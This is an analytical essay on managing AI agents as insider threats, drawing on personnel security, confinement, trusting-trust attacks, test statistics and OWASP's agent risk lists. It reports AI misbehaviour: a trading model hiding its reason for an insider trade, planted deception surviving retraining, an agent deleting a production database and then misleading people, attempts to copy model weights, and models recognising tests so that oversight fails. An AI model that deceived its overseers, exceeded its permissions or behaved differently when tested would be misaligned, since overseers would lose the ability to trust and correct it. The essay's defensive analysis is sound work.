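Separation of duties splits a sensitive process so that nobody can complete it alone. In a finance department, the clerk who adds a supplier to the register can't also approve payments to that supplier. The two-person rule is stricter and requires two people to approve the same act. Both rely on the second person having separate judgement and a separate conscience. A dishonest clerk has to find a colleague willing to join in, and a colleague who is asked may report the request.

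To illustrate the benefit with invented numbers, suppose two checkers must both approve every payment, and each misses 5% of the fraudulent ones. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same fraudulent payment is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, or 0.25%. Out of 10,000 fraudulent payments, 25 would get past both checkers, compared with 500 for a single checker.

Now suppose the checkers are two copies of one AI model with the same blind spot. Whatever fools one copy fools the other, and 500 fraudulent payments get through, as if the second checker were not there. Most real pairs would fall somewhere in between. If $p$ is the rate at which each checker misses bad payments and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

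$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.05$, the joint probability is 0.25% if the correlation is zero, as for the independent pair, and 5% if the correlation is one. A correlation of only 0.2 gives 1.2%, nearly five times the independent figure.

This arithmetic also assumes that both checkers are trying to catch bad payments. If the copies share a hostile aim and recognise payments that serve it, they may approve all 10,000. The company would then be worse off than with one honest checker, and might not know it, because every payment would carry two approvals. Two dishonest clerks can also collude, but they first have to find each other, which copies of a model may not need to do because they have the same dispositions.

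Martin and Mercer propose using models from different vendors to check each other's outputs, which they compare to colleagues noticing when one of them goes astray. This should make the models' failures less correlated, though probably not independent, because vendors train their models on much of the same human writing. Checkers can also share a blind spot because they rely on the same evidence. If two checkers both use the ledger to confirm that someone phoned the supplier, a false entry will mislead both, even if they come from different vendors. A second checker that consults the phone records would be more useful than one from another vendor that reads the same ledger.

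Using a person as the second checker restores much of the independence but loses some of the speed the company bought the agent for. Any second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly holds up 2% of honest payments, the two together hold up almost 4%.

Separation of duties is vulnerable to the same problem. Martin and Mercer point out that organisations choose AI systems because they can process large volumes of data quickly, so these systems tend to get broad access. One agent may both register suppliers and pay them. Giving the two tasks to separate agents, each with only the permissions its task needs, limits the damage one confused agent can do. If both agents run on the same model, though, they have separate logins but not fully independent judgement.

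### Monitoring for unusual behaviour

US agencies must be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks, with software that flags anomalous behaviour. They combine the results with other information about the user, such as foreign travel and contacts, financial disclosures, disciplinary files and, where applicable, polygraph tests. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) groups the government's 26 minimum standards into six categories. The first five mostly prepare for the sixth, in which analysts put the information together and decide how to respond.

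Insider-threat analysts look for changes in a person's work habits and for warning signs in their life outside work. If a clerk who normally handles forty invoices a day copies the whole customer list at three in the morning, analysts can spot the change, and they have more reason to investigate if the clerk also has new debts. An AI agent works at any hour, and its workload may vary a hundredfold for innocent reasons. It also has no personal debts or foreign travel for analysts to examine. Comparing it with its peers may not help either, because if every copy of the model skims a little from each payment, skimming will look normal.

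Colleagues are another source of warnings. The US standards require agencies to train cleared employees, within 30 days of starting and every year after, to recognise and report the signs of an insider threat. But an AI agent may do most of its work where no colleague sees it. Martin and Mercer would instead train the people who use AI systems, but it isn't clear what signs to teach them. Practitioners still struggle to find valid predictors of insider risk in people, and know less about models. Martin and Mercer add that a model's training data probably included every publicly known insider case, which could help it avoid detection.

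But an agent can leave a far more complete record than a person does. A company can store everything the agent read, every tool it called and the text it generated on the way to a decision. An investigator could then replay the afternoon the accounts agent paid the false invoice and check whether it ever placed a call. Employers can't read a clerk's thoughts, and privacy rules limit how closely they may watch the clerk's screen. The US policy on insider threats requires agencies to consult lawyers and civil liberties officials about monitoring, and to protect whistleblowers. Nobody yet has to protect an agent's own privacy, though its log may contain other people's private data.

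A complete log of an agent's actions is stronger evidence than a complete log of its stated reasons. Martin and Mercer caution that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out does not literally depict how it reached its answer, though they add that people's explanations of their own decisions have the same weakness. The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot tamper with it.

### Deterrence

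US agencies require cleared staff to sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor their network activity and use what it finds against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. A banner on the network gives the same warning. These warnings deter people who want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison, and who believe they might get caught.

Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the AI counterpart of disciplinary sanctions, but a sanction deters only something that foresees it and acts to avoid it. They describe an experiment in which a language model playing a stock trader received an inside tip and traded on it, even though it had information that the company disapproved of insider trading. The model then hid its real reason for the trade from its manager. Martin and Mercer suggest that most people would infer that they should obey management if they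 want to keep the job, but that this was not obvious to the model. This interpretation explains the trade better than it explains the concealment.

If some agents act to avoid being shut down, the threat of shutdown might make them behave, or it might make them hide their conduct more carefully. The same is true of dishonest employees, but an employer knows what they stand to lose. A notice about monitoring in an agent's prompt might also change its behaviour by acting as an instruction rather than a deterrent. That would be useful, but it would offer little protection against an agent that disregards instructions.

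Martin and Mercer mainly suggest deterring outsiders, by persuading them that any attempt to recruit or manipulate an organisation's AI will fail and become public. This could work on the fraudster who hid text in the invoice, because he can go to prison, but it has no effect on an agent that nobody manipulated.

### Early intervention

Personnel security tries to reach people before they do harm. Pistillo and colleagues quote CISA's advice to engage insiders who are "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act". NPSA likewise stresses that there are chances to step in before the risk escalates, in principles that WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority Setting the Foundations* summarises for water utilities. The practice depends on people moving towards harm gradually and showing signs of it, and on a manager being able to respond, for example by settling a grievance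 or moving an overworked employee to another job.

AI systems, like employees, can gradually get worse. Martin and Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep modifying a system's instructions until it no longer behaves as it did when first deployed. New data can also change its behaviour. A company can check for this by running the same tests every month and comparing the results. If they get worse, the company can return the system to an earlier state, which it can't do with an employee, by restoring the old instructions or, where the vendor allows, the previous version of the model. The vendor can also retrain the model.

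The comparison with a human insider fails for an agent whose goals went wrong in training. Its goals were wrong before it was deployed, so there is no earlier period of good behaviour to compare it with and no grievance for a manager to settle. Retraining may not remove the problem either. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models to act maliciously in covert ways and then tried to train the behaviour out, but some of the deception survived. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the result is evidence about how well retraining removes it, not how often it arises.

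### Removal of access

When an employee leaves, the organisation closes their accounts and collects their badge, but they still have what they remember. This is why NPSA's definition includes people who used to have access. An AI agent is easier to remove, because the organisation can cancel its credentials in seconds and stop every copy at once. Martin and Mercer include exit procedures in their list for people but not in their list for AI, because they find it less plausible that a system could keep causing harm after its removal.

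That seems right if the company controls the credentials. It fails if the agent administers the system that grants them. The company would then be in roughly the same position as San Francisco was with Childs. It would also fail if an agent had copied its model weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a computer outside the company's control. Pistillo and colleagues list attempts at such copying among behaviours that researchers have observed in preliminary forms, in research settings rather than in ordinary use.

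Martin and Mercer also see no obvious parallel to the employee who turns hostile shortly before leaving, because current language models are not self-aware. Self-awareness is probably the wrong test. If an agent is pursuing a goal and has information that its removal on Friday will end that pursuit, acting on Thursday serves the goal even if the agent is not self-aware.

Replacing a dishonest AI agent is less of a remedy than replacing a dishonest employee. A company that dismisses a clerk hires a different person, but if it shuts down an agent and starts a fresh copy of the same model, the new agent has the same tendencies.

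### Rules written for persons

Pistillo and colleagues published their memo in June 2026 for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, with a co-author from the AI Policy Network. They argue that US insider-risk rules mostly fail to cover AI systems. A section of the 2017 defence authorisation act and a Department of Defense instruction both refer to "a person", and the manual for contractors who do classified work defines insiders as "personnel". The 2012 national policy likewise defines an insider as "any person with authorized access". Meanwhile the department, now called the Department of War, has put AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users.

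To close the gap, the memo calls for a programme that would specify which behaviours disqualify a model from access, monitor the model for as long as it is in use, and set procedures for containing it, withdrawing its permissions and formally reviewing the case. An agency would also keep verifying a model's reliability after buying it. This is a sound recommendation because a vendor can change a model after the sale.

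The gap may be narrower than the memo suggests. Agencies already have to monitor user activity on classified networks, and an agent that works through an employee's account should leave traces there. But an agency may have no one assigned to check those traces for signs of a misbehaving model. Replacing "person" with "entity" throughout the rules would not be enough, because the rules also require signed agreements and awareness training, which don't suit a language model.

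Pistillo and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. This is true of the harm, since a leaked file does the same damage whether an analyst or an agent sent it, and both can send it using access the agency granted. But the memo's conclusion goes too far when it describes the models themselves as functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. An agency can practically run an agent through thousands of trial situations, but can't deter it with the threat of prison. Two officers who check each other's work also offer protection that two copies of one model may not. An agency that took the claim literally would put effort into warnings that may have no effect on an agent, and might overlook tests it could never run on its staff.

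The memo's recommendations of testing, monitoring and control are more selective than its slogan, and none is equivalent to deterrence. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that AI may pose a higher risk than people, because programmes already monitor people. Whether it does depends on how often models misuse their access outside the laboratory, and the memo's only evidence on this is what it calls "occasional examples" of anomalous behaviour, taken from press reports.

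## What stops working when the deputy pursues its own goal

After its repair, Tymshare's compiler can't overwrite the billing file. It holds a capability for the statistics file, STAT, and otherwise only the capabilities that users hand it. Suppose a dishonest programmer at Tymshare wrote the compiler. The compiler could still put false figures into STAT, copy a user's source code there for the programmer to collect, or plant a flaw in the program it compiles for the user. Tymshare can't prevent this by withdrawing permissions, because a compiler has to read source code, write statistics and produce a program. There is also no improper request for the operating system to refuse, because no user is exploiting the compiler's authority.

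In this version, the hostility comes from the programmer, because a compiler has no goals. An AI agent with its own goal would put its users in the same position even if every programmer were honest.

### Confinement and the untrustworthy compiler

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's service program on a system that is assumed to block all unauthorised access. The program can still harm the customer by not performing as advertised, or by leaking the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad performance short of certifying the program. He was more hopeful about preventing leaks, which he called the confinement problem.

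A service can leak data through storage that its owner reads later, as the hostile compiler does with STAT. It can also leak through a channel it needs for its job. In Lampson's example, the service can encode data in the bill, because the owner must receive a copy. Restricting the bill's form reduces the leak but still leaves a few bits or tens of bits. The service can also use covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on how busy the machine is.

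Lampson's remedy for bills and covert channels is "masking", in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. The customer calculates the bill from published specifications, and the service can only accept or reject the job. A company could mask some of the accounts agent's outputs, for instance by having ordinary software generate each payment reference from the purchase order. It couldn't mask the agent's emails to suppliers without fixing every word in advance, which would leave the agent nothing to write. Lampson also requires that a confined program keep no memory between calls, and that any untrusted program it calls be confined too. Many agents are useful because they remember earlier work and call other services, so confinement suits a narrow job better than a general assistant.

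Lampson points out that bad performance leaves the customer with wrong outputs as evidence, while a leak usually leaves none. But the evidence helps only if somebody can tell that an output is wrong. Tymshare could not tell that the figures in STAT were false without a second count of language features. A flaw in a compiled program can be even harder to find.

Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explains how such a flaw can escape even a careful reader. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so an existing compiler has to compile each new version. Thompson described altering the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result accepted a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this alteration, so he added a second one that inserted both alterations whenever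 the compiler compiled its own source code. After compiling this version once, he could delete both from the source. The clean source code still produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they didn't write entirely themselves. Hardly anyone could write all the code they use, but a flaw that leaves no trace in the source may leave one elsewhere. According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack internally. Someone in another department noticed that the compiled compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

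A language model's training data and training code are loosely like source code, and its weights are like the compiled file. Someone could read all the training data without discovering that the model had acquired an unwanted goal. But Thompson planted his flaw deliberately, whereas a model might acquire a goal that nobody intended. His flaw also did one fixed thing, while an agent can respond to a new obstacle with a new plan.

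### Defences built for a misled agent

CaMeL protects the model that plans the work from outsiders by keeping untrusted text away from it, but this doesn't protect the user from a planner that pursues its own goal. Suppose the planner writes a program that pays a registered supplier for goods nobody ordered. CaMeL's interpreter checks where each value came from and finds nothing wrong, because the planner has read only the company's request and the supplier's details come from the company's own register. A policy that allows payments only to registered suppliers still limits the damage, because it applies regardless of who influenced the agent.

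A filter on incoming documents also can't detect that a model has its own goal. It receives the same documents either way, so it raises an alarm equally often. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* states this as a general proposition about any defence that reads from one layer of an agent system when the attack lies entirely in another. The proposition follows almost directly from the survey's definitions, and it doesn't cover a defence that also observes what the agent does.

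A person who must approve an agent's action can refuse it, but often decides from a description that the agent wrote. If a fraudster has deceived the agent, the description repeats the fraudster's claims, and an approver who looks at the original invoice may notice something odd. But an agent with its own goal can choose which facts to mention, and it may be the only one that has read the whole file.

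The company can reduce this dependence by having ordinary software fill in the approval form from the payment instruction itself, showing the account, the amount and whether the account is on the register. The approver can then check the purchase order and the phone records directly. This works well for a payment, which has few parts, but much less well for a change to thousands of lines of code, because the approver may need the agent's summary to understand it. Approval also requires that what people examine is what takes effect. In Thompson's case, a reviewer who read and approved every line of the login program would have approved harmless code, and the machine would have run something else.

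Repairs after an incident are also less effective when the agent has its own goal. If the company starts stripping hidden text from invoices, a fraudster has to find another way to get text to the agent. Outsiders do adapt, as the attackers in Narisetty and colleagues' review did, but they can only influence the agent through what it reads. If the agent wanted the money for a project of its own, the same repair would leave it with both its goal and the bank credentials.

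The results of a repair can help the company work out which problem it has. If the losses stop once the hidden text is gone, an outsider was probably responsible. If money keeps reaching the same beneficiary by new routes, it is more likely that the agent has a persistent goal of its own. New routes alone are weaker evidence, because an agent under pressure to clear the queue by five o'clock may also try to get around each new obstacle.

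### What a clean test establishes

Testers can observe what an agent does without relying on its explanations. Suppose the agent makes a forbidden payment with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

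$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

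A rate of 0.1% may still be too high, because a company that pays 10,000 invoices a year could expect up to ten forbidden payments. To lower the bound to one a year, it would need about 30,000 clean trials. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate, and finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures at scale.

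*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to eight suites of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. A model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 prompts. Such tests can still rule out higher rates. Ruling out a rate of 1% by the same standard takes only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large.

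The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 120 invoices and make 25 slightly different versions of each, they have 3,000 trials but much less than 3,000 trials' worth of information. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of versions in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With $m = 25$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 trials count as about 880, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but similar trials always make a clean run easier to obtain.

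Published results don't always provide the $n$ this formula needs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero failures from AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, and Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, so neither can simply be used as $n$.

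### When the agent can recognise a test

A clean test result bounds the failure rate only for situations like those tested. Kaur shows that it puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption linking deployment to testing, because the failures could all occur in situations that are rare in testing but common in use. Testers can make that assumption more plausible for the hurried agent by adding deadlines and unanswered phones to the trials. But if an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, more varied invoices won't help as long as it still recognises them as tests.

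A simplified model, with invented numbers, shows how much the bound weakens. Suppose the agent never makes a forbidden payment when it takes a situation for a test, and makes one with probability $b$ when it takes the situation for real work. Let $d$ be the share of tests that it recognises, and $f$ the share of real jobs that it mistakes for tests. Its failure rate is $(1-d)b$ in testing and $(1-f)b$ in use. A clean run bounds only the rate in testing, at about $3/n$, so

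$$\text{failure rate in use} \;\le\; \frac{1-f}{1-d} \times \frac{3}{n}.$$

The table gives the result for 3,000 clean trials if the agent mistakes 10% of real jobs for tests.

| Share of tests recognised | Upper bound on failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.18% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 100% | None |

The ordinary bound applies in the top row, where the agent is as likely to mistake real work for a test as to recognise a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the company can compensate by running nine times as many. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough. But a clean run doesn't reveal which row the agent belongs in.

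More elaborate statistics don't remove this difficulty. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), testers continue until an upper bound on the chance of a previously unseen failure drops below a chosen threshold. The basic version assumes independent inputs from a single evaluation distribution, so it gives no protection if the agent behaves differently elsewhere.

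Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 deployment transcripts. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. But the models were asked directly, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether they would make the distinction unprompted or act on it. The deployment transcripts also came from public sources, so trials that a company builds from its own past invoices might contain fewer clues.

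*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, writing down that it is a test, and acting on that recognition. The evidence about acting on it is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. An experiment by Anthropic suggests a larger effect. When researchers altered the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its expressions of test awareness, the model became more likely, in some cases, to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can recognise a test without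 writing that it has, and altering its activations may affect more than what it writes.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being under evaluation so often that the results would have been unreliable. The decision was reasonable because a clean result would have been informative only if the model behaved the same way when it didn't think it was being evaluated, and the organisation had specific grounds to doubt that.

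Testers can check their procedure on a model that they know has the fault, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose a testing campaign catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If it finds nothing wrong with a new model, the odds that the model is faulty drop by a factor of nine, since $(1-0.9)/(1-0.1) = 1/9$. Using a positive control is far more efficient than adding thousands of similar prompts. However, if the new model recognises the campaign as a test and the control model did not, a clean result lowers the odds by less than a factor of nine.

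Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to make it behave as though no test were taking place. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The researchers had created the difference themselves, so they knew what they were looking for. A company that rents a model through an online service usually has no access to its activations.

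### Whether an "agentic insider threat" is undetectable

*A Systematic Survey* uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent whose goals went wrong in training. It claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent. That claim is much stronger than the evidence supports, and it rests on defining the agent as one that passes, which can't establish what tests are able to find. If a gallery defined a master forger as one no expert can catch, then by definition experts would never catch one, but the gallery still wouldn't know how many of its paintings were fake.

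The definition leaves out the agents that testing is most likely to catch, such as one that has a bad goal but recognises only some tests. In the simplified model above, an agent that recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves in 5% of the rest would fail one trial in 200, and almost certainly at least one in 3,000. Under the survey's definition, it would then not count as an agentic insider, although it has the kind of goal the company fears.

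The survey's own account of the threat also weakens the claim. Some of its agentic insiders carry a dormant trigger from training. For these it recommends adversarial training and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), both of which a developer can use before deployment. Others drift from their intended behaviour only after deployment, so there is nothing to detect beforehand. The survey concludes that detection should shift to continuous monitoring at runtime. Yet it also lists correct performance under "monitored/test conditions" as a property of the threat, which, taken literally, would defeat runtime monitoring too.

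In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) rightly make a narrower claim, that behaviour in tests can't prove a model lacks a property, because a model that hides the property throughout testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model without it. Other methods might still find the property. They cite a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to data. They also cite probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, which caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

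Those results are encouraging, but a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. Seth and Sankarapu add that outside evaluators generally lack the access to weights and activations these methods require, and that interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap alone.

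Other writers use "insider" for a different threat. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes insider risk as coming from a compromised or misdirected agent with valid credentials, which is much closer to a confused deputy. Testers can check for that weakness before deployment by planting injections in the material the agent reads. A company that applied the claim of undetectability to this kind of insider too might skip a useful test.

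### What still works

The hostile compiler still can't write to the billing file, because it has no capability for it. Similarly, a bank that refuses payments to unregistered accounts will refuse them whether the agent is deceived, hurried or diverting money. In *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, Coffee (2004) drew this lesson from Thompson's lecture, arguing that important systems need independent technical and procedural limits on what they can do. The limits have to be outside the agent's control. If the agent can add suppliers to the register, the bank's rule no longer restricts it.

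Records and comparisons also remain useful if they do not come from the agent. For instance, a warehouse's delivery record can reveal a payment for goods that never arrived. Lampson's point about wrong outputs then helps the company, because it can check the agent's outputs against independent records.

Defences against outsiders remain necessary, because an agent with its own goal could still be fooled by a fraudster's hidden text. Tests still provide a useful bound on mistakes and overreach by agents that behave the same way in trials as at work. A failure during testing shows that the agent can make the forbidden payment, but not why it did. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions there will have no consequences.

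## Limiting an agent's permissions whatever its motive

A company that can't tell whether its accounts agent is gullible, hasty or dishonest can still decide how much money the agent may move. To send a bad payment, the agent needs a payment tool, a login that the bank accepts, and nobody in a position to stop it. The company can restrict the tool and the login, and give someone the power to block payments, without knowing the agent's goals, so on this view a defender doesn't have to determine the motive first.

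### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of security risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", which *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines as the vulnerability that lets an application do damage when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction".

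The entry lists two common triggers: the model makes something up because the prompt or the model itself is poor, or someone injects instructions through a user's message, a compromised tool or another agent. The definition is broad enough to include an agent with a goal of its own, although the examples don't mention one. "Malfunction" is also an odd word for a model that is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

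OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes:

- **Excessive functionality:** the agent's tools do more than the task requires. A developer wants an agent to read documents, for instance, and installs a tool that can also edit and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions:** a tool has more rights on another system than it needs. A tool meant to open one user's files may log in with a privileged account that can open everyone's, which repeats the mistake Tymshare made with its compiler.
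- **Excessive autonomy:** the application carries out a high-impact action, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone confirming it.

A company can fix one of the first two problems and leave the other. Suppose the accounts agent's payment tool has no function for adding suppliers, but the login it uses can add them. An agent that can also run arbitrary commands might use that login directly. OWASP therefore advises developers to avoid open-ended tools such as a command line, and to have the system that receives a request decide whether to allow it. The bank should enforce a payment cap, because a cap that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the agent following them.

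In OWASP's example, an assistant summarises a user's incoming mail. A hostile email tells it to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The developer could give the assistant a tool that only reads mail, restrict its login to reading, or make the user press "send" on every message. None of these requires detecting the hostile text. The first two would also stop a misaligned assistant that tried to forward the mail without being told to. The third would stop it only if the user read the message before sending it.

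OWASP puts logging and rate limits in a separate group. They reduce the damage from excessive agency by giving people time to notice a problem, but they don't prevent excessive agency itself.

In the August 2026 edition of the list, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Only one of the ten categories was replaced, with "hidden context exposure" taking the place of "system prompt leakage". The security vendor Akamai still describes excessive agency in terms of functionality, permissions and autonomy, so the basic idea seems not to have changed.

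### A second list that separates causes

An agent's excessive authority doesn't explain what it did with that authority. The security company Trend Micro argued in 2024 that intent is particularly useful for understanding rogue AI, and noted that OWASP covered intent only in a separate governance checklist. In December, OWASP (2025) released a list of ten risks for AI agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, and several entries address the cause of an agent's behavior.

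In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario use the category ASI01, "agent goal hijack", for attacks that steer an agent towards the attacker's objective. They cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. The accounts agent that obeyed white text in an invoice also fits this category.

ASI03, "identity and privilege abuse", covers an agent that acquires authority it shouldn't have. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a slide presentation by the list's chair, gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful access token for the code-hosting service GitHub. When the assistant hands a task to a less privileged agent, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker then sends a request to the second agent, which uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. Sotiropoulos calls the second agent a confused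 deputy. The hijacked agent in ASI01 is also a confused deputy, but it needs a different fix. Separating untrusted text from the model that acts would help with ASI01, while ASI03 calls for credentials that don't carry over from one task to the next.

ASI10, "rogue agents", is the entry closest to the untrusted insider. The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues describes it as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The slides, in a version marked as a release candidate, summarise the entry as "Compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals" and call such agents autonomous insider threats. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, written after the release, repeats that summary.

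The word "or" means that ASI10 can apply to an agent nobody has compromised. Sotiropoulos's fuller explanation supports this reading, since it replaces "malicious" with "misaligned" and lists drift in the agent's behaviour as a cause, alongside repeated injections and compromised components. His example, which involves no attacker, is the Replit coding agent. By his account, it invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading responses. But the label doesn't establish that the agent had a hidden aim, and he cautions on another slide that "deceptive" behaviours are "not a Terminator Movie".

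The entry applies better to an agent that goes wrong than to one that was wrong from the start. Palo Alto Networks describes rogue agents as compromised by an attacker or "misaligned through cumulative errors", and advises companies to define each agent's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. An agent whose goals went wrong in training may never depart from its normal behaviour.

The hurried accounts agent is hard to classify. No attacker redirected it, it used only its own credentials, and it was neither compromised nor clearly malicious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, applies ASI10 to any agent that "behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorized scope". That rule would give the same code to the hurried agent, the diverting agent and any agent that a criminal deliberately operates. The codes also overlap, and the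 registry assigned 964 codes to 451 incidents, with 350 incidents (78%) receiving more than one. Overlap is reasonable in an index of mechanisms, which is how the registry uses the list, but a company can't infer a single motive from a code.

Under both OWASP's agentic list and NIST's guidance with NSA and CISA, a limit on an agent's permissions can be justified without knowing why the agent misbehaved, but classifying the incident requires knowing the cause. The guidance separates instructed from uninstructed actions. Goal hijack (ASI01) counts as instructed, while ASI10 could fall into either category, because an agent turned by repeated injections would arguably be acting on instructions, but one that drifted without an attacker would not. Tech Jack Solutions also credits NIST's January 2025 evaluations with documenting "agent hijacking", which closely matches ASI01. In agent hijacking,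 hostile text leads an agent to make unintended tool calls that its permissions allow. A NIST researcher also served on the board that reviewed OWASP's list.

### One set of permissions, two estimates

Suppose an American company has an accounts agent of the same kind. All the figures here are invented. The agent makes 20 payments a day, the bank caps each payment at $5,000, and the average payment is $500. One payment in 1,000 goes astray by mistake, and the company never recovers the money. If the mistakes are no larger than other payments, the expected loss per day is

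$$20 \times 0.001 \times \$500 = \$10.$$

Over 250 working days, that comes to $2,500, which most companies would accept as the price of the service. A hostile agent with the same permissions could take, in one day,

$$20 \times \$5{,}000 = \$100{,}000.$$

The second figure is 10,000 times the first. Diverting every payment instead of one in 1,000 multiplies the figure by 1,000, and raising each payment to the cap multiplies it by another ten. The permissions look safe to a planner who expects occasional mistakes, but not to one who expects hostility.

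The hostility can also come from an attacker rather than the agent. David C advises assuming that an attacker can use every tool the model can call, and that assumption leads to the same $100,000.

Even losses from honest mistakes can approach the higher figure. The $10 estimate assumes that mistakes are occasional, but a software fault can repeat one mistake on every payment. *Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, describes how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, after a deployment error left dormant code from 2003 running on one server. There was no outside attacker, and the firm's automated system was authorised to make every trade. A company therefore has reason to limit how much a model can lose in a day, even if it has never considered whether the model might be hostile.

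The table compares some limits the accounts company could choose. On an average day it pays out $10,000 in total.

| Limit | Most the agent can send in a day | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 payments of up to $5,000 | $100,000 | None on an ordinary day |
| Same, with the cap lowered to $1,000 | $20,000 | A person must handle every larger bill |
| Original cap, with a daily total of $15,000 | $15,000 | The agent stops early on unusually heavy days |
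| Original cap, registered suppliers only | $100,000, but only to suppliers on the register | A person must register each new supplier |

A limit on the daily total allows the smallest loss here and still lets the agent pay a single $5,000 bill. But it limits only one day's loss. If nobody compares the bank statement with the purchase orders for 20 working days, a hostile agent could take the full limit each day, for a total of $300,000.

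The company can tell that a cap is worthwhile without knowing the motive, but to decide how tight to make it, and so how much inconvenience to accept, it needs some estimate of how likely hostility is. If the chance that someone hostile controls the payments on a given day is $h$, the expected loss from hostility under the original limits is $h \times \$100{,}000$. This exceeds the \$10 expected loss from ordinary mistakes when $h$ is above one in 10,000.

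### Permissions by role and by task

Least privilege requires a company to know what access an agent needs for its work. Many companies decide this for people by role, so a systems administrator has access that a receptionist doesn't. Some companies, and some vendors of agent-management software, are now extending this to AI by giving an agent the same access as the employee it works for.

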